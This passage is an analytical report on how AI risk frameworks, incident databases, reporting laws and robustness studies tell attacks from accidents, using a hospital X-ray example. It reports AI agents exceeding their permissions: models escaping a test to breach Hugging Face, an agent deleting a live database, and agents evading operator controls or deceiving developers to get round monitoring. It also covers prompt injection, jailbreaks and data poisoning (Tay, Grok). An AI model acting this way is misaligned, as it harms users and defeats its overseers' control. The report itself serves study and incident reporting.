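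The measuring stage has separate lines for accidents and attacks. In line 2.5, NIST asks for evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and for any limits on how well it works outside the conditions it was developed in. The hospital would record the missed enlarged hearts there. In line 2.7, NIST asks for an evaluation of security and resilience, which would cover the altered images. NIST doesn't prescribe particular tests in these lines, though it has tried some out in a separate evaluation programme called ARIA.

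A buyer could therefore compare both error rates for systems A and B from the earlier example, because the rate on unaltered images and the rate under attack would appear on separate lines.

Line 2.6, on safety, is less balanced. It requires the remaining risk to stay within what the organisation will tolerate, and safety measurements to reflect reliability, robustness, monitoring and the speed of response to failures, but it doesn't list security. An assessor who used only the listed measurements could pass the system because accidental missed diagnoses were within the hospital's limit, even if missed diagnoses caused by attacks pushed the total over that limit.

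The hospital can correct this when it manages the risks, because it then ranks them by likelihood and impact, whatever their cause. NIST warns that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that a secure but inaccurate system is undesirable. However, the framework has no rule for choosing between A and B. NIST says measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but that the choice depends on the values at stake.

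### The later documents

NIST has since published more detailed guidance, much of it about one kind of danger. In the newest documents, "super intelligence" or "SI" usually means AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to change the term in September 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST has renamed its general 2017 page on AI to *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

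The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies the main framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page gives the profile's release date as July 2024. The twelve risks it describes include accidents, attacks and misuse. Confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, is usually an accident, while help with chemical or nuclear weapons is misuse. The information security entry covers both attacks on a model and cyberattacks that a model makes easier. If the X-ray system reported a fracture that wasn't there, the hospital could look under confabulation, but it would need the information security entry if a hidden instruction in a referral letter had caused the false report.

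NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, deals only with attacks. The 2025 edition sorts them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. For generative AI, the goals include enabling misuse, so a jailbreak counts as an attack even if the user only wants a forbidden answer. The taxonomy doesn't cover the new scanner, because no attacker is involved.

In November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which concentrates on attacks on AI agents. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and NIST (2026) calls the AI 100-2 series "historical" in its announcement. The public can comment until 18 December.

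NIST addresses misuse in a separate draft, AI 800-1, which it issued in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The draft covers powerful models that could help people cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, so an insurer would find little in it about the stranger's X-ray. The most recent related document is a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model. Developers often measure uplift to judge how much a model would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. NIST asked for comments on that draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

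Two other projects start from cybersecurity. The Cyber AI Profile, which ExecutiveGov describes as supporting NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, reached a preliminary draft in December 2025. It is mainly about attacks and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and preparing for attackers who use AI.

The other project, which NIST proposed in August 2025, is a set of security control overlays that adapt existing security measures to AI. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*, NIST researcher Martin Stanley says the overlays should help federal agencies manage threats specific to AI. The catalogue they build on, SP 800-53, also covers human error, natural disasters and structural failures. Like the NIS 2 directive, the catalogue would help protect the hospital's computers from accidents but would not show whether the X-ray system can read the new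 scanner's images.

The main framework was also under revision in August 2026, with the 2023 definitions still in place. According to NIST, the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes don't affect the distinction between attacks and accidents. NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes healthcare, but as of April 2026 it had released only a concept note.

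### When an agent acts without instructions

NIST drew a sharper line between accidents and attacks in October 2026, in guidance it wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that get around its operator's rules or controls, and neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to do so.

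If an agent deletes a hospital's files because an email contained a hidden instruction, the agencies would attribute the deletion primarily to an attack, because they treat the action as instructed. If nobody had planted an instruction and the agent deleted files its operator had told it to leave alone, the deletion could be a control incident.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is a system or its information. The same event can be both, which fits the July 2026 breach better than the labels people tried at the time. OpenAI, whose models went beyond their test, had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, regardless of what the models intended.

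Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the model apparently mistook a real target for part of its exercise, and people could disagree about whether it was acting "uninstructed".

Ordinary mistakes don't fit either definition well. When the X-ray system misses an enlarged heart, it hasn't broken any rule about what it may do, and probably nobody's data is at risk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an announcement of a workshop report, has a broader list that distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Missing the enlarged heart would be a malfunction under this list.

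### Two catalogues that sort differently

Other organisations have placed the same problems under different headings. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue that Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, produced for developers and auditors. It is a translation of a German text from 2021. Its six main dimensions include reliability, which covers robustness, and "safety and security", which German expresses with the single word *Sicherheit*.

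The catalogue covers adversarial examples under robustness, along with disturbances such as image noise. An assessment would therefore deal with a grainy X-ray and a deliberately altered one in the same section, although NIST would put the altered one under security. This grouping is convenient for an engineer who has to make the model less sensitive to small changes. But a tester might try only random noise and call the system robust, so an assessor using the catalogue needs to report the results for random noise and deliberate alterations separately.

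*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* puts reliability and "Security and Misuse" in separate categories, but its main worked example, the leaking of personal information, belongs to a third category, privacy. The taxonomy separates a risk from the mechanisms that can produce it, so auditors can test the same risk with and without an attacker.

The example uses published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses in the model's input and counted how often it revealed them. It revealed none when it had seen no demonstrations of a model revealing an address, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one demonstration and in 84% after three. The three rates average 45%, which is not the rate in any of the three situations.

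Eticas grades a risk by its worst result, so the model received an E, the lowest grade. It also received a "systemic" flag because it did badly on more than one test. A hospital that saw only the E could wrongly assume that the model leaked addresses whenever anyone asked. The hospital would learn much more from the three rates, which auditors can report without deciding whether a leak is fundamentally a privacy problem or a security problem. The figures illustrate the method, but the model is old, so they are poor evidence about current systems.

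### Whether separate documents are enough

Separate documents have a practical advantage, because the attack taxonomy has room to explain adversarial examples, which NIST mentions in only one sentence of its chapter on trustworthiness. A vendor who worked through the taxonomy would be unlikely to forget about attackers but could still overlook the new scanner, and a small hospital might read only the main framework. The extra documents also leave the overlap between robustness, resilience and security unchanged, so NIST's documents are better at dividing up the work than at preventing confusion about which category a problem belongs to.

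NIST does have a way to combine the results. In October 2026 it invited comments on a revised guide to managing technology risks across an organisation, including those from cybersecurity and AI. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide promotes combining information about different risks and expressing it in financial, mission and reputational terms. Organisations would record the risks in a register, a list senior managers can use to compare them. The hospital's accidental missed diagnoses and those caused by attacks could then appear in the same list, and a manager could see whether the total exceeded the limit.

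A register would help less with the flaw in the exposure settings, because each team had rated its half of the problem as minor. The manager would add two low scores and get a low total. To avoid this, the two teams would have to discuss the flaw before either scored it.

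## Whether incident records can tell attacks from accidents

A hospital that keeps a risk register needs some idea of how often each kind of failure happens. NIST suggests public incident reports as one source, and several organisations now collect them for AI. These reports could show how common attacks are compared with accidents, but only if the people who label them know what caused each failure and agree on what "intentional" means.

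### One database, several meanings of intent

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of more than 1,500 incidents, mostly drawn from the news. Under its editorial guide, an event qualifies if it caused or nearly caused harm, and if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without an AI system or "AI-enabled use". Editors can apply this test without deciding what anyone intended, so they could accept both an X-ray system missing a collapsed lung and a fraudster cloning someone's voice with a voice generator that works perfectly.

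Other groups add labels afterwards. The first set came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the results for 100 incidents: 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and four that were "deliberate or expected".

The annotators judged intent from the point of view of the people responsible for the system. They chose "accident" if the system had acted unexpectedly, and "deliberate or expected" if at least one responsible party would have expected its behaviour. When a clinic alters an X-ray and the hospital's system reports a disease that isn't there, the result surprises the hospital, so the attack would count as an accident. The 4% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of incidents that were attacks.

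The annotators also recorded the type of failure. They attributed 35 incidents to poor robustness, which they defined as unsafe operation caused by changes in the system's environment or inputs. The new scanner and the altered image would both fit this definition. The type of failure was unknown or unclear in 22 incidents.

CSET later replaced the question about intent. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators now judge whether someone developed or deployed the AI to cause the harm. They would answer yes for a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, but no for the altered X-ray, because neither the vendor nor the hospital wanted a false result. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* page omits this field, so it provides no newer count to compare with the 72 accidents.

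Another set of labels, called Goals, Methods and Failures, describes the technical side of an incident. The causes it covers include insufficient training data and concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes over time (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Such labels would help an engineer with the new scanner. But annotators have to work from public information, which limits how precisely they can identify a cause (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Outsiders can rarely tell, for example, whether a model is biased because its developer gave poor instructions to the people who rated its answers.

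### How half the incidents became intentional

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has a simpler label for intent. According to the AI Incident Database, the options are intentional, unintentional and other. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to apply the label to the whole AI Incident Database, and the model classified about half of the incidents as intentional.

The jump from four in a hundred to about half has little to do with attacks on AI systems. The tracker covers many more incidents than CSET's first set, and its label isn't limited to the intentions of the people responsible for the system. Its largest category is harm by malicious actors, and the vast majority of those incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Most of the people behind these incidents were probably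 misusing AI tools that worked, rather than attacking an AI system.

Hoffmann's CSET report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) separates attacks from accidents. It divides intentional harm into misuse, attacks on AI systems, and "harm by design", where the developer built the system to do harm. Unintentional harm can come from an AI failure, from a person who failed to catch the system's mistake, or from a working system that someone put in the wrong setting.

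Hoffmann applied these categories to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, and most incidents had unintentional causes. Most attacks in the database took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. The attacks that did cause harm were often jailbreaks used to get forbidden material from a chatbot. Hoffmann allows an incident to have several labels. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a scam email, for example, has both attacked and misused it.

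In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell misuse from harm by design. When a fake nude photograph appears online, outsiders usually don't know which model produced it. Someone may have built a model for the purpose, or a user may have misused an ordinary image generator. In other borderline cases, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. That rule is fair, but it makes the unintentional share somewhat larger.

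### The OECD's monitor and reporting form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection with more than 16,600 entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automated process in which language models read news reports, classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and then write a summary and add details. The details listed include the type of harm, its severity and the country, but not intent.

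The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. The cause of an incident can take longer to emerge. For example, Hugging Face reported a breach by an attacker, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind it.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media and cyberattacks. These themes are useful for following press coverage, but a cyberattack may target an AI system or use one.

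The OECD also wants people to report incidents directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item covers how the AI system was related to the incident. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error, failure to comply with the law, "overreliance and intentional misuse", and "other".

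None of these options describes an attack on the system. Someone reporting the altered X-ray might choose "direct cause", because the system gave a wrong answer, or write an explanation under "other". The misuse option also covers very different behaviour. Perset and colleagues' examples are a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool, and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent.

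One optional item covers wrongful use, and another lets people link an incident to digital security. Both could help a reader understand a single report, but they would be less useful for counting attacks, because a blank answer could mean that there was no attack or that the person skipped the item.

### Records that begin with an attacker

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base that catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. It separates real incidents from exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to see whether they could. The current version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 31 ATLAS case studies as of July 2026. With so few examples, some of them exercises, ATLAS is better for learning how attacks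 work than for estimating how often they happen.

Bieringer and colleagues propose a fuller record for AI security incidents, based on interviews with twelve specialists. Each vulnerability would have its own entry, linked to separate records of the incidents it contributed to. The flaw in the X-ray system's exposure settings would therefore have one entry, linked to a record for each time a clinic exploited it. Each incident record would include the access the attacker needed, the defences already in place, the harm and the attacker's intent.

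Half of the specialists had asked for the item on intent, which is meant to confirm that the event was a security incident. But the definition of an AI security incident doesn't mention an attacker. It covers any event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to one of several harms. A burst pipe that shut down the X-ray service and delayed urgent treatment could meet the definition but fail the check on intent.

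The scheme does not cover the offensive use of AI, so a deepfake fraud would not count as an attack on an AI system. It doesn't yet cover AI agents either. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted it as the basis for a reporting standard. Early readers complained that it was bureaucratic and that it included questions the person reporting might not be able to answer.

Under the definitions used in these schemes, the three X-ray cases would probably receive the following labels:

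| Scheme | New scanner | Altered image | Stranger's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's first intent label | Accident | Accident | Deliberate or expected |
| CSET's 2025 categories | AI failure | Attack | Misuse |
| Repository's intent label | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Intergovernmental reporting form | Direct cause | Direct cause or other | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
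| Security incident record | Not covered | Security incident | Not covered |

Only CSET's 2025 categories give each case its own label.

The choice of sources can determine the proportion of attacks to accidents in a dataset before anyone labels the records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security risks against 6,639 labelled records. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of AI harms and controversies. About 95% of the records concern security, but that share reflects only which sources the researchers chose. A vulnerability record may also describe a weakness that nobody has exploited, rather than an attack.

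### How far coders agree

Coders seem to agree more about what happened than about why. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines 1,901 incidents from three databases, and its two coders reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned one main cause to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, the coders' agreement about the cause, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and 0.67 is the lowest score that supports tentative ones. Improper and malicious use were among the hardest causes to tell apart.

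Some of the cases Jiao and colleagues classified were clear. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers put this down to a lack of robustness and reliability. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to make fake nudes of their classmates, and the researchers classified this as malicious use. The case would be harder to classify if a pupil had made such an image as a joke and shown nobody, because the coder would have to judge the pupil's motive from a news report.

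Bieringer and colleagues tested agreement on only five incidents. They used the Jaccard index to compare the labels chosen by three coders. The index divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either used. The average was 0.71, which they considered good. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 0.55, so they recommend using language models only to support human coders. MIT rates its own tool more highly, describing its agreement with an expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts.

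Coders can also agree on a cause and be wrong, if they all rely on the same mistaken article. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check 253 records of incidents involving other AI agents against the most detailed sources they could find. The agents confirmed 168 records and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

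Wang and colleagues then tested many of the reported causes by experiment. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed the fact that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The researchers built an offline copy of this setup and a second copy that differed only in having a separate, temporary database for the tests. They then ran current models in both. The effect of the blamed cause is

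τ = Pr[ h | do(H) ] − Pr[ h | do(¬H) ]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard that the report blames, and "do" means that the experimenter put the hazard there or took it away. The models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it, so τ was about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 such reconstructions. A successful reconstruction is much better evidence about a cause than a coder's reading of the news. It shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm, but it can't prove that it did so in the original incident, because the researchers had no access to the companies' logs. If an intruder had secretly given the original agent an instruction, a reconstruction based on the public report would leave it out.

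Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker, whereas MIT's tracker classes only about half of its incidents as unintentional or other. The figures are compatible because the collection includes only cases in which an AI agent took a harmful action through a tool, which excludes most deepfake fraud.

### The duty to report under the AI Act

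Companies know more about their failures than journalists do, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they have little incentive to share what they find. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
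- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries.

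The definition doesn't mention intent. In September 2025 the Commission published a draft explanation, the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which gives four examples of incidents and malfunctions: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. An attacker could cause any of these, although all four sound like ordinary failures.

A factory might use a camera system to stop a robot arm whenever a worker comes near. If a saboteur put up a printed pattern that made the system overlook people, the arm could injure a worker. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's documentation. The system would have failed to perform as intended, and the worker would not have been hurt if it had worked, so the provider would seem to have a duty to report the injury.

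The draft then narrows the duty to report by limiting causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users. The factory was using the camera system as intended, so sabotage by an outsider should still be reportable. If an employee had tampered with the system to speed up production, the provider could argue that this was unexpected use. The same physical change might therefore have to be reported if an outsider made it but not if an employee did.

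A provider would seem to have a weak case for the broader claim that no attack counts as intended use or foreseeable misuse, because Article 15 requires providers to prepare for attacks, including inputs designed to fool a model. The draft also links Article 73 to NIS 2, the EU cybersecurity directive that covers malicious acts. A severe disruption reported under NIS 2 can also count as a serious incident under Article 73 if it is irreversible and an incident or malfunction of the AI system caused it. The draft makes no exception for disruptions that began with an attack.

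The European Commission could settle the matter by adding a one-sentence example of an attack to its final guidance, which does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. The AI Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules on which the duty depends, so the Commission still has time to add the example.

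The investigation rules could also affect whether anyone finds the attacker. Providers must investigate without delay, but until they have told the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and altered log files. A provider under attack will want to install a fix at once, but the fix might erase evidence of the attack. The provider should therefore notify the authority first, which it can do with an incomplete initial report.

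The X-ray vendor would send few reports under Article 73, because for medical devices the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Medical-device law governs the reporting of other harm. But the draft's section on indirect harm includes the example of a physician who misdiagnoses a patient because of a wrong analysis of a medical image. If the vendor followed that example without reading the exception, it could report a misdiagnosis under the wrong law.

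### California's mixed list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of the largest AI models. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured
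- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first is usually an attack. The second can be misuse, because the law's catastrophic risks include expert-level help with making biological weapons. The third and fourth can happen without a human attacker. Developers must explain why an event qualifies, so the state should be able to tell the four kinds apart even though they share a name.

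However, the thresholds are high. The theft of a model's weights would not count under the first category if nobody was hurt. The state's first annual summary, due in January 2027, will combine and anonymise the reports. If it gives only a total, readers won't be able to tell how many reports involved stolen models and how many involved uncontrolled ones.

### When the developer chooses the label

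A company that reports its own incident may prefer one explanation to another. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, but he also admitted that the company had made a critical oversight.

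Critics thought the oversight mattered more, because anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that people would try to make a chatbot say offensive things. Some users only had to tell Tay to repeat their words. MITRE includes Tay among its ATLAS case studies as an example of data poisoning. Under CSET's first definition, the incident would be an accident, because Microsoft didn't expect the result. Both labels are defensible, since the users acted deliberately and Microsoft had left them an easy way to misuse Tay.

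The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was harder to settle in the developer's favour. After an update in late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. By one estimate, it was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom began investigating X, the social network where many of the images appeared.

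X warned that it would punish users who made illegal images. In mid-January Musk said that Grok generated images only when users asked for them, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, which the company would fix as bugs. These statements attribute the images either to misuse by users or to attacks.

"Attack" poorly describes most of what happened. Many users replied to a photograph and asked Grok to put the woman in a bikini, which required no jailbreak. "Misuse" is more accurate, but it leaves out xAI's decision to release a tool that carried out such requests. X later announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, a restriction it could have introduced before the update. A record that listed only "malicious users" would omit that restriction, which is probably the most useful detail for another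 developer.

An incident record could list the facts behind the company's explanation without adopting the explanation itself. For Grok, these would include what users typed, whether they had to get around a safeguard, what the developer had tested and what it changed afterwards. The record could list the company's label separately, with its source and date, so that editors could add a different account later.

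### What the counts can support

Even perfectly labelled records would not show how common attacks are, because newspapers don't report a random sample of failures. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or fit current debates. Suppose hospitals have 1,000 accidental failures and ten attacks in a year. If journalists report one accident in a hundred and half of the attacks, a database of their reports would contain ten accidents and five attacks. Attacks would make up a third of the records but about 1% of the events.

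Incident records could also undercount attacks relative to accidents. A hospital will probably notice if its system keeps missing enlarged hearts after a change of scanner, but a clinic that alters X-rays for money tries to hide it, and its successful attacks may never enter any database. Correcting for both errors requires knowing what share of attacks and what share of accidents go unreported.

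Trends have the same weakness. The number of recorded deepfake incidents may rise because more people commit fraud, because journalists have become interested in the subject, or both. The databases also don't record how often people used each kind of system without trouble, so a hospital can't turn incident counts into a failure rate.

The counts work better as minimums. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents wrongly probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. If someone has checked the records, as Wang and colleagues did, a report can say, for example, that at least 62 incidents with no attacker caused real-world harm, but it can't conclude that 86% of all harmful agent failures have no attacker.

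Individual cases can be more useful than totals. The school weapons detector case gives other schools a reason to test similar products on everyday objects and to have a person check each alert before armed police respond. Schools can do both without knowing how often such detectors fail, or whether the next false alarm will be triggered accidentally by a bag of crisps or deliberately by a pupil.

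## Whether one set of tests can cover both

A school that tests a weapons detector on lunch boxes and umbrellas learns how often it raises a false alarm, and might also learn something about whether a pupil could deliberately fool it. If ordinary tests predicted resistance to attack, or the reverse, a buyer could pay for only one set of tests. Researchers first looked for such a link in models that recognise objects in photographs.

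### Snow, fog and a beaten defence

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test with no attacker. It uses software to damage photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. The test measures average performance across all the damaged images, not the worst case.

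Hendrycks and Dietterich scored models' errors on damaged images relative to AlexNet, an older network whose score they set at 100. A newer network, ResNet-50, scored 76.7, so its error rates on those images were about a quarter lower on average. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on undamaged images, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When the researchers measured only how much each model's error rate rose once the images were damaged, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It did better on damaged images mainly because it was more accurate in general.

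They also tested the defence that Qi and colleagues cite, which attackers had already beaten. They showed a model sequences of nearly identical images in which the picture gradually tilted, for example, or grew brighter. With the defence, the model changed its answer 41% less often. This result measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a sequence counts as perfectly consistent.

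### How errors in noise point to attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that a model's mistakes on images with random noise and its vulnerability to small deliberate changes have the same source. Their argument treats an image as a point in space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a list of 3,072 numbers, and so a point in 3,072 dimensions. The model gets some of the nearby points wrong. Random noise moves the image in a random direction and usually misses those points, but an attacker can choose the direction that leads to the nearest one.

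In the simplest kind of model, a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise in each of the 3,072 numbers, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, which for 1% is −2.33. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise typically moves the image by σ√3072, or 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause a mistake with a change about 1/24 the size of noise that the model handles correctly 99% of the time.

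Greatly reducing a model's errors in noise makes it only somewhat harder to attack. If the model got only one noisy copy in a million wrong, Φ⁻¹ would be −4.75 and the nearest error would be 0.48 away. Errors in noise would be 10,000 times rarer, but the attacker would have to push the image only about twice as far.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was close to correct for most of their test images. A model for reading handwritten digits was an exception, because it had become more resistant to small changes without getting better at reading noisy images.

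A noise test can still be an easy way to catch a bad defence. Ford and colleagues examined several defences that attackers had already beaten, and none had improved accuracy on noisy inputs. A model that does badly in noise is very probably open to attack too, but an attacker may need only a slightly larger change to the input to fool one that does well.

Passing an attack test also did not reliably predict performance in ordinary conditions. Training a model on attacks made it better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. With the most severe contrast change, it was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for a model with ordinary training. A new scanner might well change the contrast of every X-ray, so a vendor whose model passed the pixel attack test could still be badly wrong about how it would perform with the new scanner.

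### Photographs that nobody altered

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that cope with artificial changes, such as fog added by software, also cope with photographs that differ for ordinary reasons, such as a new way of collecting them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions.

They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model gets 80% of the standard images right and 75% of the new ones, and another gets 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new images, but it has lost 14 percentage points and the first has lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated

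ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracy of model f on the standard and the new images. β is the accuracy on new images that ordinary models usually reach when they do as well as f on the standard ones. A positive ρ means that the model copes with the change better than its general accuracy predicts.

By this measure, robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, was at most a weak guide to robustness on unaltered photographs. Most techniques for making models robust did not help. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, but the gains were small. One of the best models gained 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than predicted.

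Models trained against attacks did have some success with video. Taori and colleagues took groups of nearly identical frames and scored each model on the frame where it performed worst, which is close to what an attacker would choose. The models trained against attacks beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But that training had lowered their general accuracy, and the versions built on ResNet-50 still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below their ordinary counterparts.

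Ford and colleagues expected resistance to attacks and to corruption to improve together, but Taori and colleagues found little sign of this in natural photographs. Much of the conflict comes from their different definitions of an ordinary disturbance. The formula for noise covers small random changes to every pixel, and an attack also makes small changes to pixels. The formula doesn't cover how an object photographed from an unfamiliar angle differs from the training images. Taori and colleagues also didn't count improvements that greater general accuracy could explain.

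Hendrycks and Dietterich seem to disagree with Ford and colleagues about whether a defence that attackers have beaten can still be useful, but the two groups tested different defences. They also used different measures: Hendrycks and Dietterich counted how often a model changed its answer, while Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in noise.

Images from the hospital's new scanner are probably more like the unaltered photographs than like images with random noise added. This is consistent with the X-ray experiments by Guo and colleagues, in which adding noise did not help.

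### Agents that succeed some of the time

The models in those experiments are far weaker than today's, and they only labelled pictures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks. Some tasks were airline customer service requests, such as changing a booking. Others involved searching the web and working with files.

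Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made some of the agent's tools fail and altered the format of the data.

Their measure of consistency for a single task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. A buyer therefore has to look at accuracy as well.

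Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little. Most agents handled tool failures well. Many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions, although the latest models had generally improved somewhat.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, but their results still suggest a risk of attack. If harmless rewording can change what an agent does, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the agent makes a mistake the attacker can use. An agent that handled every rewording correctly could still obey an instruction hidden in an email, since none of the reworded tasks contained hidden instructions.

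Researchers who repeat a task k times often report both pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass∧k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass∧5 is 59%.

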